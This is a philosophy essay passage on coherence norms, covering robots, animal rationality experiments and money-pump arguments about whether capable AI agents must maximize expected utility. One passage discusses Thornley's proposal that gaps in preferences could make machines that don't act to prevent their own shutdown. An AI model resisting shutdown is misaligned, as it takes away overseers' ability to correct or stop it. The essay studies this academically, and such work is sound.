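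The psychiatric exception concerns which beliefs indicate an illness, so we can't read it as the claim that agreement makes a belief rational. Someone could consistently accept the exception and still think that half the population has contradictory views about luck.

### What is left for a robot?

The planning robot, which leaves the lift out of its plan, has no species whose history could determine how it should think, but its designers' purposes might do so instead. On Millikan's account, an artefact can derive a function from what its makers intended it to do. If they intended the robot to produce plans that work, a plan without the lift is a malfunction. Foot would add that the robot's goodness in this sense depends on our interests, whereas a wolf is good or defective as a wolf whatever anyone wants from it.

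To see whether the designers' purpose can explain coherence, imagine that two companies build the same robot. One wants parcels delivered. The other wants to study how office workers treat a robot that gets stuck, so it deliberately kept the fault. The robots have the same goal, the same entry about the lift and the same faulty plan, but only the first company's robot is malfunctioning. Yet if the goals are intentions and the entries are beliefs, both robots are incoherent in the same way, because neither can reach its goal with its plan. An outsider could see this without reading either company's instructions.

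One could object that the designers' purpose helps determine whether the robots have beliefs and intentions at all. If the second company installed the "goal" only as a prop, perhaps its robot doesn't intend to go anywhere. Beattie similarly holds that a magician's words don't state a theory. The purpose would then determine what the robot's states were, and so whether they could clash, but it would not provide a separate standard of coherence for each company.

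Some robots also acquire their behaviour through training. Suppose engineers want a robot to deliver parcels to the third floor, so they reward it whenever it scans a parcel with a third-floor label. It learns to scan parcels in the lobby and leave them there. Training preserved whatever led to scans, much as natural selection preserves whatever leads to offspring. Millikan's account might then assign the robot two conflicting functions, one from its designers and one from its training. To know whether the robot is incoherent, we have to find out whether it has any aims of its own, and choosing between these functions won't tell us that. We might test this by moving the scanner to the third floor and watching what the robot does with the parcels.

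## Are animals subject to coherence norms?

Biologists readily describe a foraging starling as rational, while many philosophers hold that humans are the only rational animals. They often mean different things by "rational". In *Meanings of Rationality* (2006), the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three senses of the word. In the process sense, which philosophers and psychologists favour, a belief or action is rational if it results from appropriate reasoning. In the economic sense, a creature is rational if its choices are consistent enough for us to describe it as maximizing some quantity, regardless of how it makes them. In the biological sense, behaviour is rational if it helps spread the animal's genes.

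An animal can be rational in one sense but not in another. In *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, Gigerenzer discusses a case from Kacelnik and two colleagues in which animals sometimes try a food source that yields less, to find out whether it has improved. This makes their choices look intransitive, but the animals benefit from it.

Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, argue that neither the economic nor the biological sense of "rational" bears on the philosophers' claim that only humans are rational. Even a digestive system can be efficient, and an addict who gets as much of the drug as possible is maximizing something. In the biological sense, any successful plant would be rational. Melis and Monsó look instead at how we explain what a creature does. If a woman catches a ball, we explain it by what she saw and wanted. We explain a twitch in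 her forearm by nerves and muscle, and the human ability to catch things by natural selection. Only the first of these explanations is at what philosophers call the personal level, and the dispute about whether only humans are rational concerns beliefs and actions at that level.

Coherence norms belong at the personal level too, since they are requirements on attitudes. But most experiments on animal choice test economic rationality, because researchers can check it from choices alone. An animal's choices may violate an axiom of economic rationality even if the animal has no attitudes that could conflict.

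### Davidson's dog

Donald Davidson argued against animal belief in *Rational Animals* (1982). He used Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, if the oak happens to be the oldest, a question we have no idea how to answer. He held that beliefs come only in networks, so the dog would also need to believe, for example, that trees grow and can burn, and nothing it does shows that it believes these things.

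Davidson did not think this settled the matter. His main argument has three steps:

1. A creature that thinks at all must have beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief must have a language.

Davidson defended the second step with the example of surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. To be surprised in his sense, you must notice that what you believed was false, so you need some idea of what a belief is and how it can differ from the facts. For the third step, he suggested that we get this idea by comparing our reactions to the world with those of someone we talk to, though he admitted that he could not prove this was the only way.

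If Davidson is right, the dog, the gray jays from the opening section and the sunflower are all arational. The second step of his argument is the easiest to doubt, because a creature might correct its mistakes without having any concept of a mistake. Melis and Monsó imagine a gazelle that scans a waterhole, finds it quiet and starts to drink, then hears a rustle and runs. On their account, the gazelle first believed it was safe to drink and then believed it wasn't. It had to be sensitive to the evidence, but it didn't have to think about evidence or its own beliefs.

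A defender of Davidson could reply that a thermostat also changes its state when the room changes, but some animals do more than this. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose one of two cups that might contain food, then offered to swap it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often if they hadn't seen which cup the food went into. In another experiment, Jones and Call always blocked the view and varied the number of hiding places, with the same effect. A chimpanzee could behave this way just because it expected less food from the cup, so the result doesn't prove that it has the concept of error. But it shows that an animal without language can take precautions against being wrong, which is much of what we would expect the concept to help with.

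### Korsgaard on instinct and reflection

Christine Korsgaard regards animals as agents guided by instinct, and she does not object to the idea that they have beliefs. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) and elsewhere, she distinguishes intelligence from reason. Intelligence is the ability to understand connections between things in the world, while reason is the ability to consider connections between our own attitudes and ask whether one gives us grounds for another.

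Korsgaard distinguishes intelligence from reason. Suppose a cat wants the fish on the counter and has learned that it can get up there by climbing a chair. Learning this took intelligence. To use reason, the cat would have to notice that it wants the fish and believes the chair is the way up, and ask whether it should therefore climb. Coherence norms concern exactly the connections that Korsgaard says only reason can examine. If the cat ignores the chair, it may be tired or unwell, but on her view it has not failed to meet a demand of reason.

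This makes reflection very important, although people seldom reflect. Most of us climb on the chair without asking whether our attitudes support doing so, and, as Pollock argued, we couldn't consult a norm before every step of our thinking. Korsgaard therefore has to say that the ability to reflect puts us under the norms even when we don't use it. This is plausible if being subject to a norm means being open to criticism that one could understand, but less so if the norm only marks certain combinations of attitudes as defective, since the cat's want, belief and inaction fit together badly whether or not the cat can reflect.

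### Reasons that don't travel

*The questions of animal rationality*, the introduction to a 2006 collection edited by Susan Hurley and Matthew Nudds, considers whether animal behaviour can be rational because of something other than human-like reasoning. Hurley thought it could. She thought animals had islands of practical rationality, so that an animal might act for a reason in one setting but be unable to apply the same reason in another.

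One of her examples was Sheba, a chimpanzee in Sarah Boysen's laboratory. Sheba had to point at one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got that dish, and Sheba got the other. She kept pointing at the fuller dish. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba pointed at the smaller number and got the larger reward. But when the sweets were brought back, she pointed at the fuller dish again.

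If Sheba knew while looking at the sweets that pointing at the emptier dish would get her more, she was means-end incoherent, because she wanted more sweets, knew how to get them and did something else. But perhaps she knew this only when looking at numerals, in which case she was merely ignorant in front of the sweets. Hurley's account allows for this second possibility and suggests that a coherence norm could apply to Sheba's choices within one setting without applying across all of them. People also keep some beliefs apart, as Cherniak's camper does with her beliefs about her key and jacket, but we normally expect people to be able to combine them.

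In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez also defended thought and rational choice in animals. He held that an animal can choose rationally if it represents the outcomes of its possible actions, compares them, and acts on that comparison. But he thought that a creature needs language to think about thoughts, so an animal could not examine how its beliefs fit together.

Bermúdez also doubted that animals use logic quite as we do. An ape that sees someone hide food in one of two places, and then sees that one of them is empty, will often go straight to the other. It may have reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B". Bermúdez instead proposed that the ape represents food as present in a place or absent from it, and is disposed to expect food in one place when it finds none in the other. Melis and Monsó prefer the logical explanation because apes reason by exclusion about causes and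 hidden objects as well as locations. Bermúdez would need a new pair of opposites, like "present" and "absent", for each topic. Even on his explanation, an ape that expected food to be both present in a cup and absent from it would have expectations that couldn't both be right.

Melis and Monsó go further than Hurley or Bermúdez, because they accept Korsgaard's standard and argue that some animals may meet it. The standard requires a creature to identify its evidence *as* evidence and to assess that evidence in thought. Humans usually show that they can do this by answering questions such as "Why do you believe that?" Melis and Monsó think a creature could also show it by responding to an undermining defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. For example, if you learn that the friend who praised a restaurant has never eaten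 there, you lose your reason to think the food is good but gain no reason to think it is bad.

In 1988 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played vervet monkeys a recording of one monkey's call announcing another group, when no other group was near. The listeners came to ignore her. They also quickly lost interest in a different call of hers with a similar meaning, which suggests that they had come to distrust the caller and not just the sound. Melis and Monsó admit that the monkeys paid less attention to the new call but didn't ignore it from the start. The monkeys could instead have treated the two calls as alike because both announce the same kind of event.

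### Is reason an addition?

Suppose some animals have beliefs but cannot reflect on them. Philosophers disagree about whether human beliefs are of the same kind. On an additive view, we perceive and want things much as a cat does, but can also inspect and correct our perceptions and desires. On a transformative view, which Matthew Boyle and John McDowell defend, reason changes what it is to perceive, want and believe, so that even our simplest perceptions differ in kind from a cat's.

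Boyle argued in 2016 that the additive view splits the human mind in two. If our perceptions and desires were just like a cat's, reason would have to control them from outside, as a rider controls a horse. We would then need to explain how the two parts affect each other and why they make up one thinker. According to the transformative view, there are no such parts. When an adult sees that the milk has boiled over, she already takes something to be true, in a way she could explain and defend.

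Children are a difficulty for the transformative view. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, point out that if rationality requires the ability to give reasons for one's beliefs, it begins between the ages of five and seven. They think evidence that reflection grows out of simpler, unreflective responses would challenge the idea that reflective minds are a different kind of mind. Such evidence would make the idea less attractive, but Boyle could accept that reflection develops gradually and still hold that it changes the rest of the mind as it develops, just as a child who learns to read can no longer see print as mere marks.

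On an additive view, the cat's belief about the chair is the same kind of state as yours would be, and it clashes with the cat's inaction in the same way. This leaves open whether the cat is answerable for the clash. On a transformative view, we can't assume that a norm on human belief also covers what we call belief in a cat. But we could still ask whether the cat's states can all succeed together, as *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* proposes, and this doesn't depend on how reflective the cat is. So the dispute matters more for who is answerable to the norms than for what counts as a clash.

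### Bees, jays and starlings

Experiments on choice cannot settle that dispute, but they can show whether animals do anything that looks incoherent. The honeybees from the opening section chose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. Three of the fifteen bees had circular preferences. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* explains this by supposing that bees compare flowers one feature at a time and don't give each flower a fixed value. Suppose flower A is shallow and holds little sugar water, and B, C and D are each slightly deeper and fuller than the one before. A bee might ignore the small difference in sugar water within each successive pair and pick the shallower flower, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over D. But the difference in sugar water between A and D is too large to ignore, so it picks D over A.

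The other twelve bees might also have compared one feature at a time, since that method does not always lead to circular choices. Their choices were also compatible with fixed values.

Each of the twelve gray jays chose 50 times between each pair of options. The birds presumably felt less safe the further into a tube they had to go.

| Choice | Average share of choices for the nearer, smaller reward | Range among the twelve birds |
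|---|---|---|
| 1 raisin at 28 cm or 2 at 42 cm | 71% | 56–86% |
| 2 raisins at 42 cm or 3 at 56 cm | 82% | 72–100% |
| 1 raisin at 28 cm or 3 at 56 cm | 48% | 32–60% |

Animals rarely make the same choice every time, so researchers test versions of transitivity that allow for variation. The strict version requires a jay to prefer one near raisin to three distant ones at least as strongly as it prefers the nearer option in either of the other pairs. All twelve birds violated this requirement, but their preferences were not necessarily circular. A bird that picks the three distant raisins about half the time does not clearly prefer them to the near one.

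Changing needs don't easily explain the jays' choices. The birds were storing the raisins, not eating them on the spot, and different birds faced the three pairs in different orders. They may have used a rule like the one suggested for the bees, taking the safer food unless the other pile was much bigger. It is then unclear whether the birds had a preference between the options at all, in the sense of an overall judgement of which was better. If preferring something only means tending to choose it, a bird that uses such a rule does have preferences, and they may be intransitive. (We could also restore consistency by redescribing the outcomes, if a jay really cares about how many raisins it leaves behind.)

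Starlings have done better on such tests. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers trained starlings either on five options that differed in how long food took to arrive or on six that differed in how likely it was to arrive. The birds then chose repeatedly from pairs and sets of three. Their choices satisfied the strict version of transitivity, and adding a third option didn't change their relative preference between the other two.

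This is good evidence of consistency in starlings, but it doesn't show that they are more rational than jays. The starlings' options differed in only one respect at a time, so the birds never had to trade food against danger. A starling that compared options one feature at a time would have produced the same consistent ranking. In an earlier experiment, where the options differed in how much the number of food pellets varied, starlings also chose transitively, but they preferred their favourite to their second choice more strongly when a third option was available.

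### A slime mould

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no neurons. It feeds by growing towards food, and it avoids light. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported an experiment in which they offered it patches of food that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Its choices were transitive. But when it had to choose between poorer food in the dark and richer food in the light, adding an even poorer patch in the dark made it favour the original dark patch over the lit one.

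The slime mould violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change one's preference between the others. Animals with brains also violate it. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002) reports that adding a third option changed relative preferences in both species. Huneman and Martens (2017) list amoebas, starlings, hummingbirds and honeybees among the creatures that have violated the economists' axioms.

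If breaking an axiom were enough to make something irrational, we would have to call the slime mould irrational, and it would be hard to avoid saying the same of an electorate. In an election, a third candidate can change which of the other two wins by taking votes from one of them. The electorate has then violated the same principle, but we don't think it has muddled preferences of its own. The slime mould may be similar. Different parts of the cell respond to different patches, and which way it grows depends on how those responses combine.

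An axiom can describe how something behaves without being a norm for it. The slime mould's choices don't show changing needs, since the effect appeared when researchers changed the options. The simplest conclusion is that it has no preferences of the kind relevant to coherence norms, only tendencies to grow one way or another.

This makes the evidence about bees and jays harder to interpret. The same kind of context effect appears in an insect, a bird and a brainless cell, so the effect alone can't be our reason for calling the jay irrational. The jay is a better candidate for having preferences because it hides food in hundreds of places a day and lives on those stores through the winter, which is hard to explain unless it keeps some record of where the food is. But keeping such a record doesn't show that the jay ranks raisins and distances, or that it would notice if its rankings conflicted.

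### The stone in the box

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test of how chimpanzees deal with conflicting information, carried out at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. An experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzee a clue that favoured one box. The chimpanzee chose, received a clue that favoured the other box, and chose again. According to Smithsonian magazine, the chimpanzees treated seeing the food as the best clue, then hearing it rattle, then seeing traces of it.

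The chimpanzees sometimes got the strong clue first and sometimes the weak one. A chimpanzee that always stuck to its first choice, or always followed the latest clue, would behave the same way in both cases. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk on experiments of this design, reports that fifteen chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the weak clue came first. This difference appeared in two separate experiments (p < 0.001 in each).

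Even so, a chimpanzee could pass by going to whichever box had the most exciting clue. In *The evolution of rationality*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, accepts that many animals might pass the simple test. His team therefore also used three containers, one with a strong clue, one with a weak clue and one with none. When the experimenters removed the container with the strong clue, the chimpanzees tended to choose the one with the weak clue. So they had not forgotten the weaker evidence after getting stronger evidence.

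The final experiment tested undermining defeaters. After the chimpanzee had chosen a box, the experimenter revealed something about the clue behind its choice.

| First clue | Reveal that undermines it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Food seen through blurry glass | A screen with a picture of an apple glued to it | A fully transparent screen |
| A rattling sound | A stone | A leaf |

The 22 chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf, and the effect was about as strong for sights as for sounds. The controls rule out the possibility that they switched because the experimenter handled the box or because something other than food came out of it. Either reason should have made them switch as often after the leaf as after the stone.

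ScienceAlert quotes Schleihauf as saying that reflective creatures are aware of why they hold their beliefs, and that the chimpanzees gave evidence of this awareness by changing their minds in this experiment. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann says it is very hard to explain the behaviour without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the research, agrees but leaves open what the reflection consists of, since chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures.

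There is a simpler explanation, however. Suppose a chimpanzee starts with a credence of 0.5 that the food is in the left box. Food always rattles, and there is a 0.25 chance that the left box contains a rattling stone, whether or not the food is there too. When the box rattles, the chimpanzee's credence should rise to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.8$$

When it sees the stone, its credence should fall back to

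$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.5$$

The stone would have rattled wherever the food was, so the noise no longer favours either box. A leaf doesn't rattle, so seeing one would leave the credence at 0.8. A chimpanzee whose expectations changed in this way would switch more often after the stone than after the leaf. But the calculation is only about boxes, food, stones, leaves and noise, not about evidence or the chimpanzee's beliefs. To behave as these chimpanzees did, an animal must work out what probably caused the noise. That inference is impressive, but in Korsgaard's terms it could still be intelligence looking outward.

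Melis and Monsó's standard therefore needs a harder test, one that an animal can't pass just by knowing about causes in the boxes. One option is to see whether an animal that has caught someone giving misleading signals also distrusts that person when they use a new kind of signal. Blakey and colleagues, including Melis, tried this with 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One person always indicated the screen that hid a reward, while another was right only half the time. Both switched twice to a new way of indicating a screen, for example from crouching to making a sound. None of the three groups followed the reliable person more than the unreliable one. All became less willing to follow either person in later trials, which might be a response to uncertainty. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that human adults do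 distinguish between the sources. The task may be too hard for a small child or a pig, so their failure is weak evidence that they can't reflect at all.

Chimpanzees may do better when reasoning about other individuals. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes a further experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box from the subject. The subject could tell whether the competitor had seen evidence, but not what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the subject did. This is harder to explain as reasoning about stones and noises, because the subject could not have responded to the content of evidence it never saw. But the effect was only just statistically significant, and chimpanzees might follow a competitor that has seen evidence out of useful habit, without thinking about why its choice is trustworthy.

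### From evidence to coherence

These experiments mainly concern substantive rationality, because they test whether animals respond correctly to evidence. If a chimpanzee saw the stone and still believed that the food was in the left box, it would be misjudging the evidence but not believing a contradiction, since the box could contain both. It would, however, violate conditionalization if its earlier credences were like those in the calculation.

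An experiment with great apes comes closer to testing consistency of belief. As Melis and Monsó describe it, O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) let apes look into two boxes through a window and choose the one that seemed to hold the bigger reward. They then turned the boxes to show a second window, where a lens sometimes made the other reward look bigger. When the two views conflicted, the apes more often looked into a box from above before making their final choice. A human who did this would probably have noticed that the same reward can't be both the bigger and the smaller one.

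The apes may have noticed this too, but they might also have become unsure which reward was bigger and looked again, without ever believing both things. In that case they avoided incoherence in a sensible way. On the version of Fink's account that requires only dispositions, this would be evidence that the norm applies to them. But that holds only if they looked again because the two views couldn't both be right, and not because a change of view made them uneasy, as contradictions made Feelgood uneasy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare how apes respond to a second view that conflicts with the first and to one that looks just as different but agrees with it. They could also teach an ape two incompatible things on separate days, then put it in a situation where both matter and see whether it keeps acting on each in turn.

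## Will capable artificial agents have to be coherent?

A honeybee with circular preferences among flowers can still feed itself, partly because nobody is trying to profit from its choices. A machine that handles a company's money might be less lucky. Some AI researchers have argued that highly capable machines will therefore have coherent preferences, whatever else they want. Steve Omohundro made the argument in papers of 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

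1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to cost it something it values.
2. Highly capable artificial agents will not accept such trades.
3. So highly capable artificial agents will act as if they maximize expected utility.

The conclusion is a forecast about behaviour, so it could be true of a machine that never calculated a utility or a probability.

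The argument draws on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give it B. People who make the usual choices in Allais's example violate this axiom. Continuity means, roughly, that the agent will risk a bad outcome for the sake of a better one if the risk is small enough. Establishing the first premise would require a money pump for each axiom.

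### Circular preferences

Suppose the planning robot can trade the time slot in which it recharges. It prefers the morning (A) to noon (B), noon to the evening (C), and the evening to the morning. It would pay $1 to swap any slot for one it prefers. It starts with the morning slot, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | The robot gives up | The robot receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
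| 1 | Morning slot and $1 | Evening slot | $1 |
| 2 | Evening slot and $1 | Noon slot | $2 |
| 3 | Noon slot and $1 | Morning slot | $3 |

The robot now has the slot it started with and $3 less. If it prefers more money to less, it has done badly by its own standards, because it could have kept both the slot and the money. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, meaning some other strategy would have done strictly better. An agent can also lose without a cunning trader. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

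An agent can also waste resources without going in a circle. Arbital describes Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer people and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. To avoid such waste, Robert must behave more or less as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of a number and would be ashamed to.

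An agent that can foresee the offers may escape the circular pump. Suppose the robot knows what the trader will offer and that he will leave as soon as it refuses. It can reason backwards from the end. At the third offer, it would pay to swap noon for the morning. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with the morning slot, $3 poorer. It would rather keep the evening slot, so it will refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between the morning slot for nothing and the evening slot for $1. The robot prefers the evening slot, so it pays once and stops.

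But foresight doesn't protect the robot from every trader. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works because the trader is persistent. Suppose the trader will visit three times whatever the robot does, and each time will offer, for $1, the slot the robot prefers to the one it has. The robot will accept on the last visit. It will also accept on the second, because two more swaps will get it a slot it prefers to the one it would get from a single swap. So if it refuses on the first visit, it will pay $2 and end up with the noon slot. If it accepts, it will pay $3 and end up back with the morning slot. It prefers morning to noon, so it accepts and loses $3, even though it foresaw everything.

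One might object that this reasoning assumes the robot will trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that avoids this objection. A resolute agent, which makes a plan and keeps to it even when it would prefer to deviate, can still escape. The robot could decide in advance to make one swap and then refuse the trader's next offer, however attractive. Circular preferences are therefore a liability mainly for an agent that can't bind itself to a plan.

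### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend with a money pump. Suppose the robot can have a larger battery (A) or a better camera (B). Like the job-seeker in the opening section, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A third option, A-minus, is the same battery with a $1 fee. The robot prefers A to A-minus, but the fee is too small to make it prefer the camera, so it also has no preference between B and A-minus.

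The robot starts with the battery. A trader offers to swap it for the camera, and the robot may agree because it doesn't prefer the battery to the camera. He then offers to swap the battery back for the camera and a fee. The robot may agree again, because it doesn't prefer keeping the camera to paying the fee and having the battery. It now has the battery it started with but has paid a fee, which it likes less than where it began, even though neither trade went against its preferences.

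The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that this gives capable machines little reason to have complete preferences. He also denied that any theorem supports the argument's first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but doesn't concern sure losses. Other results show that an agent whose credences violate probabilism may accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these results don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

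Thornley replies to the battery pump that the robot's preferences permit the loss but don't force it. At the second offer, the robot could keep the camera. He proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, a robot that has given up the battery will refuse the battery with the fee.

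The robot loses nothing by this, because it had no preference for A-minus over the camera. If its preferences are transitive, the policy never stops it from trading the camera for something it prefers. The policy would forbid such an option, D, only if the robot preferred the battery to D. Since the robot prefers D to the camera, it would then prefer the battery to the camera, which it doesn't. Thornley's general proof also assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. An agent without this knowledge may lose out, but we could then blame its ignorance rather than the gaps in its preferences.

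In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) claims to give compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. One chapter argues against resolute choice, and the book's arguments assume that what it is rational to choose now doesn't depend on options that are already gone. If he is right, the robot may choose A-minus at the second offer whether or not it once had the battery, so an agent with gaps in its preferences may rationally take every step towards a sure loss. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agents in his treatment of circular preferences seem to have no memory.

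There is some reason to think a rational agent should ignore the past when choosing. Imagine two robots that each have a camera and can pay a fee to swap it for a battery. One of them used to have the battery and the other never did. Their futures are the same, so it seems odd that only one of them should have to refuse. But Thornley needs to claim only that the first robot may have a policy of refusing, not that rationality requires it to refuse, and we can build a robot that remembers what it has turned down. Gustafsson wants to show that the axioms are requirements of rationality, while Omohundro and Yudkowsky want to predict what machines will do. Even a correct assumption about rational choice could be of little use for predicting the behavior of a machine designed to work differently.

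As Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent has complete preferences. So if we can't show that a machine will have complete preferences, we can't use those pumps to show that it will satisfy those axioms.

### Do the gaps survive?

After giving up the battery, a robot that follows Thornley's policy will always keep the camera when someone offers A-minus, just as a robot that simply preferred the camera would. Over many trades, then, an agent with incomplete preferences may come to act exactly as if its preferences were complete. This possibility matters to Thornley because he hopes to use gaps in preferences to design machines that let people switch them off. Roughly, a machine with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time would have no reason to give anything up to prevent its own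 shutdown. Unlike indifference, a gap would survive small changes in what each option offered.

John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it into dominated strategies. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) examines this worry formally. In Petersen's rule, an agent considers the plans its preferences allow and rejects any that is strictly worse than another such plan it could have chosen earlier. He proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards will avoid sure losses, even when it is uncertain about future events. The theorems don't require transitive preferences, but they exclude cycles like the one among charging slots.

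Petersen calls the gradual filling of gaps "trammelling". He argues that it doesn't occur when the agent knows which choices might lie ahead. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop. But we can't conclude that it preferred hay all along, since it could just as easily have walked towards the water. Some gaps may close in practice if the agent meets options it had never thought of. But Petersen proves that, in cases without chance events, gaps will always remain between some options, however many choices the agent faces.

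A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". In the commenter's view, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves like an agent with complete preferences.

We could check this with the small-bonus test from the opening section, starting the robot afresh many times and sometimes adding a dollar to the battery. An indifferent robot would take the battery whenever we added the dollar, and one that preferred either option by more than a dollar would choose the same option every time. A robot with a gap in its preferences might sometimes choose the camera and sometimes the battery, with or without the dollar. No single run would reveal the gap, so the commenter is right about what we can see after the first choice. But across many runs, the robot would not behave like an agent with stable and complete preferences.

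Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the battery pump succeeds if the aim is to model a machine's behaviour, but he doesn't develop the point. His main objections are separate from the pump and would apply even if every capable machine had complete preferences.

### Would capable machines avoid such losses?

Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose the robot prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow delivery to injuring someone. It also prefers a slow delivery to any gamble between a fast delivery and an injury, however small the chance of injury. This violates continuity. The robot would pay $1 to remove a 10% risk of injury, and the same to remove a risk of one in a billion. This may be a poor use of money, but it isn't a sure loss, because the robot gets a lower risk of something it wants to avoid. Gustafsson's argument for continuity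 is also only "almost" a money pump. Bales thinks we could drop continuity or treat it as a simplifying assumption, but either way we could no longer say that every capable machine must satisfy it to avoid sure losses.

The case for the second premise is that engineers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, companies will keep the systems that do well, and AI will help to improve later systems. If accepting sure losses makes a system less competent, these pressures should remove the tendency to accept them. Bales agrees that the pressures would have some effect, but doubts that they would make a machine immune to sure losses.

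One of his reasons is that successful organizations can have circular preferences. Consider a company with a board of three directors, who rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which leaves it open to exploitation. Many company boards decide this way despite fierce competition. Bales infers that either the danger of exploitation is small in practice or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

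The danger may be small for machines too. To exploit the robot's preferences about charging slots, a trader would have to know about them, have slots to trade, and want to take advantage. Coherence also gives little protection against the usual ways of losing money. Swindlers lie to their victims, and clever investors profit from people who know less. A machine with coherent preferences could lose money to either, so its designers might protect it better by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences coherent.

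Immunity also takes computation, so machines with limited resources might only approximate it. Arbital accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a machine much more intelligent than we are may still look coherent to us, because we won't be able to spot where it is incoherent. This is possible, but the prediction would then be about what humans can detect.

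A machine with circular preferences might even have a reason not to pass on coherent ones. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor coherent, it would have to leave out one of these preferences, and might reverse the last so that the successor prefers A to C. The successor would then spend resources on getting A instead of C, which the first machine would count as a loss because it prefers C.

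Bales's remaining objection is that the conclusion would tell us little even if it were true. As Shah showed, any behaviour fits some utility function, so to make useful predictions we need to know which utility functions machines are likely to have. We might, for instance, study how engineers train current systems, or argue that successful agents tend to have simple goals. But our predictions may then rest on what we know about the goals, with expected utility adding only some precision.

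Bales concludes, more modestly, that the threat of exploitation will push advanced machines towards behaving like agents that maximize expected utility, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace had already defended a claim of this kind in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). She thinks incoherent agents have an incentive to become coherent, but that this incentive changes an agent only under certain conditions. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which may be hard if the conflict is spread across many preferences. The likely loss from the incoherence must be large enough to make fixing it worthwhile. The agent must respond to the loss by wanting to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences, though someone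 else, such as its maker, could also make the changes. Grace allows that the pressure may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

She also thinks that agents usually pursue their goals more effectively as they become more coherent. In one of her examples, two people who want to go to different places keep taking turns to drive, so they cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. In another, a creature has no fixed exchange rate for red balls and might trade one for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls. Grace expects it to settle on a rate of about twelve rather than develop a bizarre new desire, such as wanting one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. She thinks processes that increase coherence would rarely produce anything like Shah's twitching robot.

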